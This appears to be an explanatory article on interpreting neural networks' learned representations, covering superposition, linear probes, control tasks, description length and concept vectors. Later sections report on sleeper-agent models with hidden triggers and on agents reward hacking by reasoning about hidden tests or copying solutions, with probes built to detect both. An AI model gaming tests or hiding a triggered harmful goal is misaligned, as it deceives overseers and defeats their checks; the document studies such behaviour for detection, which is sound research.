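# Evaluating and Improving the Learned Representations of Neural Networks to Explain Them

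## What is a learned representation, and how can it explain a network?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of simple arithmetic steps. Each step produces a vector, a list of numbers that represents the input in later steps. Researchers call these vectors learned representations because their contents depend on the network's weights, which are numbers set by training rather than chosen by a programmer. Anyone with access to the network can print out every number in a vector, but the numbers come without labels. Explaining a network by its representations means working out what the numbers encode and how the rest of the network uses them.

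### One input, layer by layer

A network from 1986 is small enough to follow from end to end. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, drew up two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Together the trees contain 104 facts about who is whose father, niece, aunt and so on. The network receives a person and a relationship, and has to pick out the relatives who fit. For the input "Colin, has-aunt", its vectors look like this:

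| Layer | Size | Vector for "Colin, has-aunt" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 24 + 12 | 1 for Colin, 1 for has-aunt, 0 everywhere else |
| Second | 6 + 6 | six values for the person, six for the relationship |
| Third | 12 | a pattern that combines the two |
| Fourth | 6 | a pattern for the answer |
| Output | 24 | high for Colin's two aunts, low for the other 22 people |

Each of these numbers is the activation of one neuron, or unit, and units computed at the same stage form a layer. Unit $j$ multiplies every activation $y_i$ from the layer below by a weight $w_{ji}$ and adds up the products, $x_j = \sum_i w_{ji} y_i$. It then maps the total to a value between 0 and 1 with $y_j = 1/(1+e^{-x_j})$. Colin's input unit is at 1 and the input units for the other 23 people are at 0, so the total for each of the six person units is the weight on its connection from Colin. The second layer represents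 Colin by the six activations computed from these weights.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts and then examined the weights. One of the six person units separated the English from the Italians. Another tracked a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. The input contains none of this information, since it represents each person only as one of 24 switches. No unit recorded a person's sex, because each of the twelve relationship words already determines the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex adds nothing. The representation had captured what helped with the training task, which differs from what a human would list about Colin. It also carried over to the four facts that Hinton had held back, with the network getting all four right after one training run and three after another.

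### Local and distributed codes

The input layer of the family network has one unit for each person. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call this a local representation in *Distributed Representations*. *Representational Capacity* (2026) gives a minimal example, a three-number code in which [1, 0, 0] stands for "Cat". In a distributed representation, such as the family network's second layer, a pattern over many units stands for each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities.

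A distributed code can represent similarity between items, whereas a local code puts every pair equally far apart. This makes generalisation automatic in a distributed code. Hinton and colleagues use the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the weights leading out of the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network's predictions about gorillas change too.

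Distributed codes can also be more precise for the same number of units. Suppose each unit responds to a wide zone of possible positions and the zones overlap. The set of active units then gives the position much more precisely than any single unit does. With $n$ units, zones of radius $r$ and a feature with $k$ dimensions, the accuracy is proportional to $n r^{k-1}$, so doubling the radius for a six-dimensional feature makes the code 32 times as accurate. Hinton and colleagues add that the scheme works only when few features are present at once. If many are close together, each zone contains several of them and the pattern of active units no longer shows which features are present.

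A unit that takes part in many patterns may not match any single concept (a property people can name), which makes the network harder to explain. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several things that seem unrelated.

### Embeddings and the residual stream

Large networks use the same ingredients in far greater numbers. Some of them produce a representation as their output, for other programs to compare or to build on, and such a vector is an embedding. (Writers also use the word for the vectors into which a language model first converts its text. The longer name "input embedding" keeps the two apart.)

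Today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token. This vector is the residual stream. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken it to a shared memory: each layer reads from the stream and adds its result, without overwriting what was there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out a rescaling operation, as

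$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output but before the MLP has. Attention (Attn) mostly moves information between tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) takes $h'_\ell$ and transforms each token's vector separately. The final vector is the input embedding plus the outputs added by every layer, so researchers can examine each contribution separately.

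Unlike Hinton's six units, the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Neurons inside an MLP have this status because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Barez and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream's whole coordinate system and keep the relevant computation. A feature, meaning a property that the network itself represents, may therefore lie along any direction in the space.

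### Features as directions

An example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea that features are directions. If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], a network that represents a sentence as the sum of its concepts' vectors encodes "dogs jump" as [2.6, 1.5].

Projecting a vector onto the "dogs" direction measures how much "dogs" it contains. The "dogs" vector alone gives 2.02, which is its length, while the sum gives 2.35. The extra 0.33 comes from "jump", because the two directions are not quite at right angles. This leakage between features is called interference.

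The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real networks work roughly like this: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces this popular wording to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. If the hypothesis holds, researchers can use simple tools to measure a feature, by projecting the activations onto its direction, and to strengthen it, by adding a multiple of that direction to the activations.

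Researchers have not settled on an exact formulation. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes two readings. On the first, each feature corresponds to a one-dimensional direction. The second is stricter and requires linearity in the mathematical sense, so two features together give the sum of their vectors, and scaling a feature scales its vector. A direction that encodes the cosine of an angle fits the first reading but not the second, because doubling the activation gives a different cosine, or a value no cosine can take, rather than more of the same cosine.

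*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are linear, universal and cleanly separate "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well. McCoy and colleagues point out that simply adding word vectors ignores word order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would receive the same vector. They propose combining each word's vector with a vector for its role in the sentence before adding the results.

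### More features than dimensions

At most $d$ directions in a $d$-dimensional space can all be at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that networks still store many more than $d$ features, using directions that overlap slightly. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions.

Red, green and blue can be represented in two dimensions by vectors of length 1, set 120 degrees apart. The vector for red projects to 1 on its own direction and to −0.5 on each of the other two, so setting negative values to zero recovers red exactly. The sum of red and green projects to 0.5 on each of their directions, which is weaker but still recognisable. All three together sum to zero, which is also the vector for no colour. The arrangement works as long as few colours occur together, and Hinton and colleagues set the same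 condition for their overlapping zones in 1986.

*Representational Capacity* notes that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with its dimension. However, a layer must also be wide enough for the features to be read back. According to theoretical results reviewed in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reading them with a single linear map requires a width that grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the vector needs a width that grows only in proportion to that number.

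Researchers proposed superposition largely to explain polysemantic neurons. If a network has more features than neurons, it has to use each neuron for several features. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks in which superposition occurs, but for large language models it remains a disputed hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition.

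### A short history of looking inside

Hinton could interpret six units by inspecting them, but this became impractical as networks grew. In 1991 Elman trained a network with 70 hidden units (units between input and output) to read simple English sentences word by word and predict the next word. Nothing in the input marked a noun as singular or plural. He then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the network's hidden states. The second direction tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. For "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the states differed along this direction throughout the inserted clause and converged at the main verb, after which the distinction no longer mattered.

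Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They kept one activation in a layer, set the rest to zero, and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse to get a picture of the pattern that had caused that activation. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. The pictures also showed that one group of fifth-layer units was responding to grass in the background, which was hard to tell from the photographs that activated the group most strongly because they seemed to have little in common.

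In the same paper, Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if a ball remained visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". A map of such scores, called an attribution map, explains a single output in terms of its input, while the layer pictures show what the network has learned to respond to across many inputs. The two can highlight different parts of an image. In a photograph of a car, for example, the strongest fifth-layer response was to some lettering, but the classification depended most on a wheel.

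This kind of attribution is hard to apply to a network without a fixed task, because an embedding contains no "pomeranian" score whose causes one could map. Later tasks that nobody has yet specified may use any part of the embedding, so anyone who wants to rely on it needs to know what information it contains. Elman's network is an early example, since its states encoded whether a subject was singular even though nobody had trained it to report this.

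Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used probes to measure what can be predicted from each layer of a network. A probe is a small model that learns to predict a property from the network's activations while the network stays fixed. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error rate of probes for the image's class fell at almost every step, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. To keep the probes small, they had pooled each channel over the whole image, which must account for part of the high error at the input.

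Researchers have since developed many more tools. Barez and colleagues describe a shift around 2020 towards studying circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a computation. They report that by mid-2024 researchers were automatically extracting features from models with billions of parameters. Their survey also covers verbalisers, which are language models that take an activation as input and describe it in text.

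### Decodable, used, complete

Results from all these tools can be mistaken for evidence of stronger claims than they support. The weakest claim is that a property is decodable, meaning that a probe of a stated kind can predict it from the activations. The kind of probe matters because a layer can make information about the input easier to use but cannot add any, so whatever the last layer reveals about a photograph was already in the pixels. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with the same picture as a dump of raw computer code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

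A probe can decode information even from an untrained network. Alain and Bengio put probes on a network for handwritten digits before training it, and its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

Whether the network uses the property is a separate question. As Sawant and Krejčí note, finding information in a layer does not explain how the model turns it into an output. Researchers usually test for use with an intervention, in which they deliberately change the activation and check whether the output changes as expected. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, use the term "representation" only when information can be reliably decoded and affects behaviour.

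Neither result shows that the search has found everything. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that had learned to output two properties of its input, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). It classified new examples perfectly on both, but in its last hidden layer the easy property accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. Principal component analysis, Elman's method, shows clear clusters for the easy property and almost no sign of the hard one. Part of the imbalance comes from the order in which the network learned the properties, and it shrank when the experimenters trained the hard property first.

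A successful intervention on one representation also doesn't rule out others with the same effect. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers language models towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that models may represent refusal in other structures that nobody has looked for.

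## Does a representation encode a given property?

Researchers usually approach this question with probes. A high score is easy to get but harder to interpret as evidence about the network. Much of the debate over interpretation from 2019 to 2022 focused on one simple task, identifying whether a word is a noun, a verb or something else.

### How probing works

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks that read a sentence in both directions. ELMo's layer 0 represents each word without its context, and layers 1 and 2 take the rest of the sentence into account. The experiment goes as follows:

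1. Choose a property. Hewitt and Liang chose part of speech, with 45 possible tags.
2. Collect labelled inputs. They trained on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word carries a tag.
3. Run the sentences through the network and record the vector $h_\ell$ for each word at each layer $\ell$.
4. Fit a classifier, the probe, to the vectors from one layer.
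5. Test the probe on sentences it has not seen.
6. Repeat for the other layers and compare.

The simplest choice in step 4 is a linear probe,

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b).$$

The matrix $W$ has a row of weights for each tag, so each tag's score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant from $b$. The softmax function turns the 45 scores into probabilities. Training changes only $W$ and $b$. A nonlinear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron, puts one or more hidden layers between the activations and the scores, and can detect properties that no weighted sum of the activations can.

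Linear probes are attractive because a network's next layer also starts by taking weighted sums, so the network could easily use whatever a linear probe can read. But they can miss information. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically, a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words) got 89.0% right and a probe with two hidden layers got 93.9%.

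For parts of speech, the linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's layer 1 and 96.6% on layer 2. From these scores alone, ELMo appears to represent parts of speech very well, and slightly better in layer 1.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a hypothetical probe score of 87.8 is high or low. Nobody can tell without something to compare it with. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo with a recurrent network that had random weights and took ELMo's layer 0 as its input. The linear probe scored 96.3% on the untrained network, only 0.3 points below its score on ELMo's layer 2, so judged by accuracy, layer 2 had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

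However, many English words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe that can identify a word can memorise its usual tag. Even a randomly scrambled vector is enough to identify the word.

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real ones, and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. Nothing in English grammar helps with such a task, and the only way to do well is to memorise the words one by one. They then defined

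$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On ELMo's layer 1 they found:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

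The large nonlinear probes gained 0.1 points on the real tags, but they could learn random tags almost as well, so their accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy on the real task and removed much of the capacity to memorise. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and is the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. The linear probe did best, though it too learned 71% of the random tags.

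Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe's selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network, 26.0 on layer 1 and 31.4 on layer 2. Accuracy is about the same on layer 2 as on the untrained network, but individual words are harder to identify from layer 2, so the probe must be using something ELMo learned.

Belinkov points out that the method suits properties of single words. It is less clear what a probe should have to memorise when the property belongs to a whole sentence.

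### Does a control task measure only the probe?

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that random tags cannot be in the representation, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them by itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this on GPT-2, a transformer language model, in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). If the reasoning holds, accuracy on random tags should stay about the same when the network's weights are reset to random values.

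They compared a linear probe and a multilayer probe with a third method, prompting, which has no separate classifier. They put a sequence of trainable vectors in front of the sentence, left GPT-2's own weights alone, and had GPT-2 produce the tag as its next token. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Reset GPT-2, real tags | Reset GPT-2, random tags |
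|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Accuracy on random tags fell for all three methods, so it depends on the representation as well as the probe. The two kinds of control also lead to different conclusions about prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, at 19.8 points. But on the reset network it scores barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least by itself.

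Hewitt and Liang's own figures fit this objection. With the same probe design, their linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags from layer 1 but only 65.2% from layer 2. Selectivity is better understood as a comparison between how easily a probe can read the property and how easily it can read the word's identity from the same representation.

### The argument from information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes altogether. They took the purpose of probing to be measuring how much information a representation $R$ carries about a tag $T$. Information theory has a standard quantity for this, the mutual information

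$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before anyone looks at the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe gives an upper limit on it. If the probe assigns probability $q(t \mid r)$ to the correct tag, its average cost $-\log_2 q(t \mid r)$ is at least $H(T \mid R)$, and the excess is exactly the probe's own error in estimating the probabilities. Hence

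$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

where $H_q$ is that average cost. A better probe brings the estimate closer to the truth. On this view researchers should always use the best probe they can build, and there is no difference between a probe that finds the structure and a probe that "just learned the task".

The argument then becomes an objection to probing itself. A layer cannot add information about its input, so the vectors hold no more information about the tags than the sentence does. They also hold no less, provided that no two sentences produce the same vectors, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild, since the vectors are long lists of real numbers and exact coincidences should be extremely rare. $I(T;R)$ therefore equals the information about the tags in the raw sentence, whether or not the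 network is trained, so we would learn about English from a perfect probe but nothing about the network.

They also criticised control tasks because the ideal solution to one is a look-up table. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They preferred to report how much information the representation adds over a deliberately impoverished version of it, such as a fixed vector for each word that ignores context. Belinkov reports that *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) showed this criterion and selectivity to be almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments.

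Pimentel and colleagues' measurements show that the theory leaves out how hard information is to extract. They used BERT, an early transformer, and a strong multilayer probe. For English, uncertainty about the tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT's vectors, and to 0.39 with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For Turkish, it fell to 0.36 with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, so BERT's vectors appeared to contain less information about the tag than fastText's. In theory that is impossible, since BERT's vector identifies the word and therefore determines its fastText vector. The probe could not learn to extract the information from 37,769 training words. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages they tested. They concluded that researchers needed a precise measure of how easy information is to extract.

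### Measuring the effort: minimum description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) had proposed such a measure a month earlier. Suppose Alice has a set of vectors with their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the vectors make the labels easy to predict, she can send a short message. The length of the message, called the description length, reflects both how well a probe predicts the labels and how much effort it takes to reach that performance.

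In the version that is easiest to run, called the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first $t_1$ labels without any help, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and carry on until all $n$ labels have gone across. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. The total over $S$ blocks, ending at positions $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S = n$, is

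$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{m=t_{j-1}+1}^{t_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_m \mid x_m)},$$

where $x_m$ is the $m$-th vector, $y_m$ is its label, and $q_{j-1}$ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first $t_{j-1}$ labels.

Suppose there are 40 words and four possible tags. Representation A separates the tags clearly, while representation B separates them only in a tangled way. For simplicity, we assume the probe gives every correct tag in a block the same probability.

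| Block | Cost with A | Cost with B |
|---|---|---|
| Words 1–10, no probe yet | 10 × 2 = 20 bits | 10 × 2 = 20 bits |
| Words 11–20, probe trained on 10 words | probability 0.5: 10 × 1 = 10 bits | probability 0.25: 10 × 2 = 20 bits |
| Words 21–40, probe trained on 20 words | probability 0.9: 20 × 0.15 = 3 bits | probability 0.5: 20 × 1 = 20 bits |
| Total | 33 bits | 60 bits |

Sending all 40 tags without a probe would take 80 bits. Probes trained on all 40 words might well reach the same accuracy on A and B, but B's message is nearly twice as long as A's.

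Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's data, using a large nonlinear probe of the kind that had shown poor selectivity. On ELMo's layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the description length was shorter for the real tags, as it should be, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random ones. On layer 1 the gap was wider, at 96 kilobits against 515. Of the ten probe designs they tried on layer 0, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter description length for the real tags.

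They also tried a second method, which penalizes the probe's weights directly and prunes units that don't help enough to offset the penalty. On layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's last two layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. The tags that took fewer examples to learn therefore also needed a smaller probe.

Description length and selectivity rank ELMo's layers 1 and 2 in opposite order. Selectivity is higher for layer 2, but the description length of the real tags is 96 kilobits with layer 1 and 115 with layer 2. The random tags explain the difference, since their description length rises from 515 kilobits to 717. Parts of speech are a little harder to read from layer 2 and the identity of words is much harder, so subtracting one accuracy from the other makes layer 2 look better. Description length is the more direct measure of whether a layer encodes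 a property in an accessible form.

However, the message length still depends on the probe and the dataset as well as the representation, as Belinkov notes, so message lengths are comparable only when the probe and dataset stay the same. The message length also doesn't identify the clue that the probe relies on. If the sentences with some property also happen to be longer, a short message may reflect only sentence length.

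### Controls that researchers now expect

Barez and colleagues recommend reporting a control task, using the simplest probe that works, showing the trend across layers as well as the best layer, and checking that results hold across random seeds and data splits. They add that a low probe score does not prove that a property is absent, and that testing whether the network uses the property requires another experiment, such as erasing it from the activations.

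Probing an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score comes from the input and the architecture. In another of Voita and Titov's experiments, a probe for parts of speech scored 97.8% on ELMo's layer 1, with a description length of 192 kilobits, and 95.7% on a version with random weights, with a description length of 294 kilobits.

Repeating the experiment with several seeds guards against reading too much into small differences. Voita and Titov found that layer 1 scored higher than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% vs. 97.31%) but lower with another (97.38% vs. 97.48%).

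Test data from a different source shows whether the probe has learned the property or a quirk of its training set. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic gave an example with "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then to pursue a harmful goal. The researchers built linear probes from generic pairs of exchanges, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the probes detected that behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%.)

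According to Barez and colleagues, the experimenters think the probes work because the trigger changes the activations so much that the two groups can be separated along many directions. If so, the transfer shows that the behaviour is easy to detect in these models, but not that the direction represents "danger". Comparing the probe with random directions would help distinguish the two explanations.

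A surface-feature baseline is a classifier that uses nothing from the network, only simple features of the text such as length, punctuation and letter sequences. It matters most when the two groups of inputs come from different sources, as they often do in tests of whether a model was trained on a benchmark.

### A strict design: "Excess Separability"

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, asks whether a language model's residual stream reveals which test questions were in its training data. The usual approach is to train a probe to separate texts in the training data from texts outside it. WikiMIA, a common dataset for this, contains Wikipedia text from before and after the training cutoff. Braun's surface-feature classifier separated the two groups with an accuracy of about 0.86 without querying the model. A probe that does well on WikiMIA may therefore be detecting topic and date.

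Braun's design starts with the data. The seen and unseen texts must be so alike that a reader could not tell them apart, ideally because somebody split a single pool at random before training. The probe reads the activations at the end of the question, before the answer appears. Otherwise it could pick up whether the model finds the answer likely, which is the very thing that contamination would change. Braun also requires:

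- the same analysis with random labels, and with random directions in place of the real activations;
- the same analysis on two random halves of the unseen texts, which should find nothing;
- a comparison restricted to texts of equal length;
- five different seeds for dividing the data into training and test portions;
- a permutation test, which shuffles the labels, refits the probe many times, and counts how often a shuffled result matches the real one.

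Excess separability, Braun's term for the probe's accuracy minus the surface baseline's accuracy, can produce false alarms when the baseline has too many features for the amount of data. In simulations where the model had seen none of the texts, it raised a false alarm 3% of the time with 96 baseline features and 99% of the time with 1,200. Because the amount of data was fixed, the larger baseline fitted less well and scored lower, which made the probe look better by comparison.

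Braun therefore tests how accuracy changes from layer to layer. The statistic is

$$T = \sum_\ell w_\ell \left(\mathrm{BA}_\ell - \mathrm{BA}^{\mathrm{plc}}_\ell\right),$$

where $\mathrm{BA}_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$, averaged over the two groups, and the weights $w_\ell$ sum to zero, so that anything constant across layers cancels out. $\mathrm{BA}^{\mathrm{plc}}_\ell$ comes from a placebo: Braun splits the unseen texts into two groups that differ on the surface and runs the same probe on them. This correction is necessary because surface differences are also easier to read at some depths than at others. On WikiMIA the placebo accuracy varied by up to 29 points across the layers of one model.

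The best test used a model with 1.4 billion parameters whose developers had deliberately put a random subset of a benchmark's questions into its training data, repeating each 7 or 50 times. The surface classifier was at chance, with accuracies of 0.508 to 0.515. One of four tests gave a significant result (p = 0.0075), but it was for the questions repeated 7 times, not those repeated 50 times, and a real effect should be stronger with more repetition.

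Braun then checked the placebo correction, which is itself an estimate from a random split. Across eight splits, the correction varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the statistic did under shuffled labels. Including that uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745, so the finding was no longer significant. Braun detected no contamination in any test, even where the model had seen the questions 50 times. A nonlinear trace could still exist, as could a very weak one, since the simulations suggest that the method doesn't reliably detect differences smaller than about one to two accuracy points between the embedding layer and the peak.

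### Probes for reward hacking

*Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a current use whose only aim is detection. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task as intended, for example by stealing an answer key or manipulating the grader. Goodfire studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50–96% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task). Typical cases included reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory despite instructions to solve the problem independently.

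A second language model can read the transcripts and look for hacks, but Goodfire considers this too slow and expensive at scale. It can also miss hacks that don't show up in the first model's written reasoning. A probe avoids the extra reading because it uses activations that the first model computes anyway.

Goodfire located its signal with difference-in-means, one of the simplest kinds of linear probe. The method averages the activations for examples with the property, does the same for examples without it, and subtracts:

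$$u = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{hacking}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{not hacking}].$$

The score for a new activation is its projection onto $u$. The examples were simple synthetic pieces of code, so the probe might have learned a peculiarity of that code. To check, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activate the direction most strongly. One was about computers designed to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another described a system that converted aerial photographs to maps and back, and cheated by using a faint signal to hide the information it would need later.

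These passages contain no code and share the theme of gaming a measure, so a quirk of the synthetic examples is an unlikely explanation. They also show that the direction responds to descriptions of cheating as well as to cheating itself, so it could produce a false positive when a model is only discussing the subject.

Goodfire reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks missed by language models that monitor the written reasoning. Accuracy is a poor measure of the probes, because a detector that flagged every rollout would be right in 50–96% of cases. The share of honest rollouts flagged by mistake matters as much as the share of hacks caught. Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause a run while a hack is in progress, and to find impossible tasks or broken test environments that encourage hacking.

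*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), a separate study, supports the claim about transfer. It covers several model families, fine-tuned on different mixtures of data. Activation patterns reliably separated reward hacking from benign behaviour, including in fine-tuned versions not used to build the detector. The signal often appeared early in the model's reasoning and persisted, which could give a monitor time to intervene before the model finishes its answer.

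## Does the network use what a probe can read?

A network can carry information that never reaches its output. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a simple case in which a layer's activations fall into two blocks. A probe can read some property from one block, but the later layers take their input only from the other, so although the probe scores well, changing the activations it reads would not change the output. This could easily happen by accident, because a layer with many dimensions has so many possible linear maps that one may well match some simple fact about the world.

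In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data in which every example had the same value of some property, such as the tense of the sentence or the number of its subject, so the property could not help with the task. Probes for the property did about as well on these networks as on networks whose task required it. Still, a probe's success is some evidence that the network uses the property. Belinkov cites a study in which networks tended to make predictions consistent with the properties that had a short description length. Tests on the network itself give stronger evidence, though how strong depends on the test.

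### Sensitivity: concept activation vectors

The mildest test asks how the output would respond to a tiny push along the concept's direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call theirs TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". To test whether stripes matter to an image classifier's "zebra" output, they collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at layer $l$. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is the unit vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. If $h_{l,k}$ is the function that turns the layer's activations $f_l(x)$ into the score for class $k$, the sensitivity of that score to the concept is the directional derivative

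$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C.$$

The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a step towards a concept would raise the class's score. If a step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

Even a random set of photographs yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" scored high for zebras, but this test eliminated it. In the layers that passed the test, "striped" was always the most important texture.

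They also tested TCAV on a case where the answer was known. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 people looked at attribution maps for two of the networks, they correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

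The score counts only the sign of each derivative, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image scores 1.0. The derivative also describes what would happen if the activations moved along $v_C$, even if real images never move them that way.

### Removal: amnesic probing

If a network needs a property, erasing it should make the network worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT. To erase what a linear probe with weight vector $w$ reads from an activation $h$, they project $h$ onto the space that the probe cannot see:

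$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

If $h = (3, 1)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, then $w \cdot h = 4$ and $w \cdot w = 2$, so $h' = (3,1) - 2\,(1,1) = (1,-1)$. The probe's score for $h'$ is $1 - 1 = 0$, and any other vector treated the same way would also score 0.

One projection is rarely enough to remove a property, because a newly trained probe can often find it along another direction. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear probe and projects out its direction until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label. On a set of word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%. A probe with one hidden layer still got 85.0%, so the guarantee covers only linear probes.

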